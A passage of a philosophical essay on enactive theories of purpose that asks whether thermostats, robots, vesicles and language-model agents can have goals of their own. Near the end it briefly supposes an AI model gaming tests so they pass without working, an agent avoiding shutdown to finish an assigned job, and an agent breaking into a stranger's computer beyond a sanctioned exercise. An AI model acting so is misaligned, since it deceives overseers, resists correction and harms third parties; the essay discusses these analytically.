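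On this approach, an organism's purpose is its own existence, or more exactly the conditions of its existence that its organization helps to determine. An animal needs prey, but its organization does not produce the prey, so prey is not part of its purpose. The approach also distinguishes cells from flames. A flame melts the wax that feeds it but depends on other conditions that it does nothing to maintain, while a cell maintains many of its own conditions, including its membrane.

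Villalobos and Ward asked for this sort of distinction, though it may mark either the beginning of purpose or just a more elaborate way of lasting. In a passage quoted in *With Kant, Beyond Kant*, Mossio and Bich write that the relevant conditions "can be interpreted as the goal" of the organization. A critic will ask why anyone *should* interpret them that way. The approach derives norms similarly, holding that an organism ought to behave in a certain way because it would otherwise cease to exist. But a fact about what would happen becomes a norm only if ceasing to exist is bad for the organism, and that was the point in dispute.

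Sachs favors the organizational approach, but he admits in his notes that it is not entirely clear why additional constraints should make such a difference. He also says the approach arguably identifies the causal structure underlying teleology without showing how teleology emerges. He still recommends it to enactivists as a basis for scientific research, and leaves open whether Jonas belongs in a broader philosophy of nature. That division seems reasonable. The organizational approach has not explained how a system that persists comes to have purposes, but it makes this gap much easier to see than the 2002 paper does.

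### What an organism's purpose would be

Weber and Varela say that an organism's basic purpose is to maintain its identity, and they call its "Yes!" to its own existence the "mother-value" of all values. Barrett, in *The Normative Turn in Enactive Theory*, finds this value ambiguous. If it is simply persistence, it rules out states that would end the organism but does not rank the rest, so it is hard to see how it could grow into human enjoyment or creativity. If it is something richer, such as growth or enrichment, it seems to conflict with the enactive idea of autonomy.

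The text supports Barrett. Weber and Varela deny that they mean mere survival, and quote Jonas's remark that if permanence were the point, life should never have started. The remark has some force, since a rock outlasts any bacterium. But Weber and Varela never say what else an organism aims at. Barrett does not think Di Paolo's adaptivity solves the problem either, because an adaptive system aims only to restore its viability, and any improvement along the way is accidental.

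Maintaining an identity also cannot mean staying the same. A tadpole loses its gills and tail and grows lungs and legs, and it would be absurd to say that it fails in its purpose by becoming a frog. *With Kant, Beyond Kant* discusses an account by Bich and Derek Skillings, in which the animal's purpose at every stage is to maintain itself as it currently is, while regulatory processes change what this involves. A related proposal is that the tadpole and the frog are one individual because an unbroken causal process connects them. Weber and Varela could easily adopt this proposal, but it would not answer Barrett, since it gives the animal no reason to prefer being a frog.

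### Whether Varela's two positions are compatible

Thompson suggests that Varela need not have contradicted himself. The definition of autopoiesis mentions no goals or functions, so Varela's early denial of purpose was correct to that extent. On Thompson's reading, his later affirmation of purpose concerns sense-making, which requires an actual organism dealing with its surroundings. Teleology would then belong to the relation between organism and environment, much as sugar is food only in relation to a bacterium that can feed on it.

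This works for *Autopoiesis and Cognition*, where Maturana and Varela were setting out a definition. It fits the Dublin talk less well, because there Varela denied teleology while describing how a cell acts to restore what it lacks, which is the sort of activity in which Thompson locates purpose. It also fits only half of the 2002 paper. An organism relates to its environment by giving it meaning, but Weber and Varela treat this as secondary to the organism's purpose of maintaining itself. That first purpose may also involve a relation, since they insist that no organism can exist apart from its surroundings. Still, Thompson says that teleology is "not an intrinsic organizational property", while Weber and Varela derive it from self-production and call it intrinsic. Thompson's version may be the better theory, but the simpler account of the texts is that Varela changed his mind, as his emails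 record.

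## What an artificial system would need to have goals of its own

Varela thought that an artificial thing could be alive or cognitive. He wanted his definition of life to cover things that people make, and he thought the soap-skinned droplets nearly met it. In the text of the Dublin talk that McMullin published, Varela begins by welcoming a new concern with "the embeddedness of the cognitive agent, natural or artificial".

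He also quoted the roboticist Rodney Brooks at length and with approval. Brooks built simple robots that had to cope with real surroundings from the start, then added abilities one at a time. One early robot had three layers of control, for avoiding obstacles, wandering and heading toward distant places. Each layer linked sensors directly to motors, so the robot had no central model of the room. Brooks concluded that explicit models only get in the way in robots this simple, and that it is better to use the world as its own model.

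This appealed to Varela because he thought brains also work without a central controller. He expected Brooks's method to produce devices that were more truly intelligent than the usual fragile information processors. But he was praising how the robots perceive and act, and he never said that they had purposes. In the same talk, he denied that even a cell's repairs imply teleology.

Weber and Varela sound stricter. They write that artifacts "always point to an external purpose they are made or used for", whereas organisms have the goal of keeping themselves in existence. They write this while discussing Kant, and say that Jonas will help them turn Kant's distinction into a material one. They mention artificial intelligence only in an endnote, which cites other work on the failure to build intelligent machines or artificial organisms by processing symbols.

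The word "always" cannot mean that everything people make lacks purposes of its own. Suppose chemists assembled a working bacterium from bottled ingredients and used it to manufacture insulin. Making insulin would be its external purpose, but it would also produce itself as wild bacteria do, so by the 2002 argument it would have an intrinsic purpose too. Breeders likewise shaped dairy cows to give milk, but the cows eat because they are hungry. On Weber and Varela's account, then, a thermostat lacks purposes of its own because it does not produce itself.

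### Four cases

To apply this criterion to a particular system, one can ask what produces the system, what sets its standard of success, and what it loses if it fails.

| System | What makes it | What sets its standard of success | What failure costs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | A factory | The manufacturer and whoever sets the temperature | Nothing; the room gets cold |
| Brooks robot | Engineers, who also repair it | The engineers who choose its behaviors | Perhaps some damage, but it does not have to move in order to exist |
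| Language-model agent with a task | A developer trains the model, and programmers connect it to tools | Its training and the user's instructions | Usually nothing; the model stays as it was |
| Vesicle that rebuilds its boundary | Chemists supply the ingredients, then its own reactions make more boundary | Its own continued existence, though it does not track how close it is to failing | It falls apart |

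The robot is a harder case than the thermostat because it moves around and responds flexibly to what it meets. In 1991, Varela and two co-authors described Brooks's work as a "fully enactive approach to AI". Froese and Ziemke (2009), in *Enactive artificial intelligence*, say that many researchers would no longer call it that. They draw on Jonas's example of a torpedo that senses its target and steers toward it. Jonas denied that sensing and moving are enough for purposive action. He thought an organism has to stay active to exist, whereas a feedback mechanism can be running or at rest and "in either state the machine exists".

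Jonas overstated this contrast. Laboratories routinely keep bacteria frozen for years, with their metabolism effectively stopped, and the bacteria grow again after thawing. Robots also deteriorate as their joints wear out and their metal corrodes. The more important difference is that a robot's activity does nothing to reverse this decay. A bacterium that swims to sugar uses the sugar to rebuild itself, but successfully crossing a room doesn't repair a robot's worn joints and may wear them slightly more.

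Engineers could give the robot an internal "value system" that strengthens some behaviors and weakens others. Froese and Ziemke do not think this would be enough. They want the relevant features of the world to matter from the system's own perspective, and a signal that engineers have labeled "good" may matter only to the engineers.

A language-model agent consists of a neural network trained on huge amounts of text, together with software that lets it act. The network receives a task and writes out a next step, such as a command to search for a file. The software carries out the command and adds the result to the text, and the network then continues from there. Xabier Barandiaran, the translator of Varela's talk, has examined these systems with Lola Almendros. Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, set three conditions for autonomous agency:

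1. Individuality: the system produces or at least sustains itself, and so distinguishes itself from its environment.
2. Normativity: this process gives the system norms of its own.
3. Interactional asymmetry: the system regulates its dealings with the environment according to those norms, and is itself the source of what it does.

The third condition separates agents from things that only benefit from what happens. A nurse may do what a patient's body needs, but that doesn't make the patient the agent.

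Barandiaran and Almendros conclude that language models fail the first two conditions and partly fail the third. Running a trained model leaves it unchanged, whereas a bacterium produces itself through its own activity. They compare the model to the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and relies on notes and photographs. It is also hard to say which part of the system would be the individual. The text changes constantly, the network applies the same operations to whatever text it receives, and the hardware would keep running if it were processing something else. Varela held that a cognitive self cannot be separated from the material that realizes it, but operators can copy a language model to another machine without changing what it does.

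Developers extend language models with memory, planning, self-evaluation, tools and other agents. Barandiaran and Almendros thought it too early to judge whether such systems could operate even "as if" they were genuine agents. That doubt is out of date because agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. But their main conclusion did not depend on such systems performing poorly. They describe a language model as a "library-that-talks", which can carry out tasks that have a purpose without having that purpose itself.

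As the table shows, failure *usually* has no consequences for the agent, but someone could attach a penalty. For example, an agent might have to earn enough money to rent its servers, and its owner might delete it if the account ran dry. The agent would then have something to lose, and it might monitor its balance much as an adaptive cell responds to a shrinking store of nutrients. But its earnings would only pay other people to maintain the machinery, and the owner could cancel the rule without changing the agent, whereas a cell's need for nutrients is built into the cell.

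The vesicle is the only one of the four that helps to produce itself. *Living Ways of Sense Making* (Thompson 2011) describes laboratory vesicles that make their own membrane-like boundary and can repair ruptures in it. They have no self-renewing network of reactions, so they cannot adjust how they deal with their surroundings. Many bacteria can detect about fifty chemicals and change course as concentrations rise or fall. Thompson concludes that self-production alone is not enough for life, let alone for purposes.

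A chemical vesicle that only repairs itself is a hard case for Weber and Varela's claim that self-production brings teleology with it, because the claim implies that the vesicle has a purpose. Thompson's view implies that it has none until it becomes adaptive. On either view, the vesicle is closer to having purposes than a language-model agent that can write software, because neither makes intelligence the criterion.

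### Could a network without metabolism have purposes?

Weber and Varela's treatment of animals makes it harder to deny that machines could have goals of their own. They say that a many-celled organism is not an autopoietic unit, but inherits its autonomy and sense-making "through the configuration of its neural identity". So a rabbit as a whole does not produce itself in the strict sense. If it still has purposes, they must come from something other than whole-body autopoiesis.

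The kind of closed organization found in the nervous system may be enough for a system to have goals of its own. Varela wrote that living identities come from "some manner of closure", and that different organisms have different mechanisms of identity. If closure can create a self without a membrane or a metabolism of its own, it isn't obvious why the network must consist of cells rather than electronic parts.

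The other possibility is that nervous systems count because their parts are alive. Weber and Varela give this reading some support by stressing that organisms are "built from cells that materially establish themselves". Requiring living parts would exclude electronics, but living parts cannot be sufficient. Skin cells cultured in a flask each produce themselves, yet nobody thinks they have a purpose as a group. Weber and Varela would need both living parts and the right organization, and they do not explain why the same organization would not produce purposes in another material.

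In his 2005 paper, Di Paolo does not rule out that some closed organization other than a living cell could have limits of its own. He had already tried to bring robots closer to having such limits. In *Homeostatic Adaptation to Inversion of the Visual Field*, published in 2000, he used simulated evolution to produce robots that approached lights. He also designed their artificial neurons so that a neuron's connections would start to change if its activity left a certain range.

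Di Paolo then swapped the robots' left and right light sensors, so that steering toward a light now took them away from it. The disturbance pushed some neurons out of their range, and those neurons' connections changed. After a while, some robots were approaching lights again, though they had never encountered swapped sensors during their evolution. The robots had evolved so that their internal stability was linked to success at the task, so regaining stability tended to restore the behavior.

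These robots have something like adaptivity, but their limits are not their own. Di Paolo chose the range of acceptable activity, and a neuron outside that range does not cease to exist. In a passage that Froese and Ziemke quote, he acknowledges that robots of this general kind are not "centers of concern" as animals are, though he thought "all the elements are in place" for further progress.

Habits might supply limits that no designer has chosen. A habit lasts only if someone keeps acting on it, and each performance makes the next more likely. Barandiaran and Almendros argue that a person's habits support each other and form an identity with its own norms. Their example is a philosopher who struggles to write a paper well because that is part of being a philosopher, even though the struggle may do nothing for the philosopher's metabolism. They therefore do not rule out language models having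 goals of their own simply because the models lack a body with a metabolism.

This makes an agent with a lasting memory a better candidate for having goals of its own than a model alone. Such an agent might, for example, read a file of notes at the start of each session and rewrite it at the end. If it adds a reminder to check every calculation twice, it will find the reminder useful and copy it into each new file while it follows it, but eventually leave it out if it stops. The reminder then survives only because the agent keeps acting on it, although the underlying model never changes.

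A single reminder is a long way from a network of habits, and losing it would not threaten anything else the agent does. But someone could build an agent with many such practices, each of which helped to keep the others going. It would at least be affected by its own activity, which Barandiaran and Almendros say a language model is not. Whether it would satisfy their condition of individuality is much less clear, since it would still depend on a model and hardware that it does nothing to maintain. (Of course, a philosopher's habits also depend on a body, but the philosopher's activity helps to maintain that body.)

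Mario Villalobos and Joe Dewhurst go further in *Enactive Autonomy in Computational Systems* (2018), arguing that even a physical Turing machine can meet the classical enactive criteria for autonomy. Its head reads and writes symbols on a tape. What the head reads affects what it does next, which changes the tape it will read later. If the tape is part of the machine, the machine's changes of state form a closed loop. They also suggest, more briefly, that someone could design a Turing machine whose existence is precarious.

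Villalobos and Dewhurst's argument works well against the view that computation and closure are incompatible. It gives less support to the claim that a computational system could have purposes, because the Turing machine's head and tape only change each other's states. Neither would decay any faster if the other stopped working, whereas a cell's enzymes and membrane keep each other in existence. The case for artificial purposes therefore depends mostly on the precarious machine that Villalobos and Dewhurst only sketch. If that machine's parts did maintain each other, an enactivist would have trouble explaining why it should lack purposes just because the parts also compute.

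Froese and Ziemke propose that enactive AI systems would need adaptivity and "constitutive autonomy", meaning that their own activity would have to bring them into being as individuals. But they consider whether constitutive autonomy is necessary, and note that robotics would need less drastic changes if it were not. They admit that building a fully metabolizing machine is impractical and may be impossible. They also grant that the link they draw between metabolism and a meaningful perspective is not logically necessary, and ask readers to judge it by how coherent the resulting theory is.

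This modest standard does not rule out machines with purposes. If animals have purposes because a precarious, self-maintaining network regulates their behavior, then what the network is made of should matter only insofar as it affects those properties. Current language-model agents lack these properties, but a future machine might acquire them without being any better at the tasks people give it.

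### Selection and prediction as sources of goals

All of this assumes that goals of one's own must come from self-maintenance, which many philosophers reject. Ruth Millikan argues in *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984) that the function of a biological trait depends on its history. Hearts are for pumping blood because pumping blood helped earlier animals survive and have offspring with hearts. Hearts also thump, but thumping isn't their function because it doesn't explain why animals still have hearts.

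Training could give an artificial system a similar history. Developers may let a model attempt a task many times, score the attempts, and adjust its parameters so that high-scoring behavior becomes more likely. If a mechanism inside the network persists because it raised the score, raising the score in that way is arguably its function, even if nobody designed the mechanism or knows about it.

The fact that people chose the scoring does not by itself make these functions external. People also chose which dogs to breed for herding sheep, and a sheepdog's urge to herd is not simply the farmer's. Training can also reinforce behavior that developers never wanted. Suppose a developer rewards a model whenever its program passes a set of tests, and the model learns to write code that recognizes the tests and passes them without doing the job. The developer wanted working software, so the model's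 goal of passing the tests this way did not come from the developer's own goals, even though the developer's scoring produced it.

Varela's account and the selection account disagree about a bacterium that comes together by chance but is physically identical to an ordinary one. It would start producing itself immediately, so on Varela's later view it would have purposes. On Millikan's view, its parts would have no functions because they have no history of selection. Many people find Millikan's conclusion strange, since the accidental bacterium would feed exactly as others do. Mules and worker bees pose the opposite problem for Varela. Their behavior makes sense partly because of how it helped their ancestors or relatives, and a worker bee that dies stinging an intruder is hardly maintaining itself.

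Daniel Dennett requires neither of these things. In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), he proposes treating a system as having beliefs and desires and predicting that it will act rationally on them. If the predictions are reliable, he argues, the system has beliefs and desires in the only sense that matters. A thermostat qualifies in a very thin sense, because there is little to predict and its behavior is easy to explain mechanically. A language-model agent qualifies much more fully. Someone who knows that it is trying to fix a program can predict that it will read the error message, try a repair and run the program again, without knowing anything about its parameters.

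Varela cites Dennett's book when he describes intention as unique to living cognition, which is odd because Dennett's argument supports the opposite view. Dennett imagines a person who wants to see the twenty-fifth century and builds a robot to protect their frozen body until then. The robot must find energy, avoid danger and make plans that its builder could never foresee. Dennett says that if the robot's goals are merely borrowed from its builder, then ours are borrowed from our genes, which "built" us to preserve them.

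Weber and Varela reasonably reply to the comparison with genes that a genetic program does nothing without a living body to interpret it, so the gene is a poor candidate for the builder. But their reply does not show that successful prediction leaves anything out. To show that, they would have to establish that self-maintenance makes something matter *to* the organism, and their 2002 argument did not establish this.

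These accounts partly answer different questions. Dennett's is the most useful for predicting what a system will do, and Millikan's helps explain why it came to behave that way. Neither predictability nor training history seems to show whether a system can be better or worse off. A chess program, for example, has the goal of winning in Dennett's sense, but it would be strange to think that losing makes it worse off. An account based on self-maintenance, like Varela's, is more attractive for explaining how a system could be better or worse off.

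### Borrowed goals and behavior

A system that lacks intrinsic purpose is therefore not necessarily safe. Jonas's torpedo can sink a ship without having any stake in hitting it. A capable agent may also protect itself in order to achieve a goal someone else gave it. If someone has asked it to finish a job, it could have a reason to avoid being switched off before it finishes, even if its own existence meant nothing to it.

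An agent pursuing a goal that is entirely someone else's can also cause harm when nobody tries to switch it off. Suppose a company asks an agent to break into a practice network that someone has connected to the internet by mistake. If the agent pursued the task single-mindedly, it might break into a stranger's computer, damage it, and carry on even if it found signs that the computer wasn't part of the exercise.
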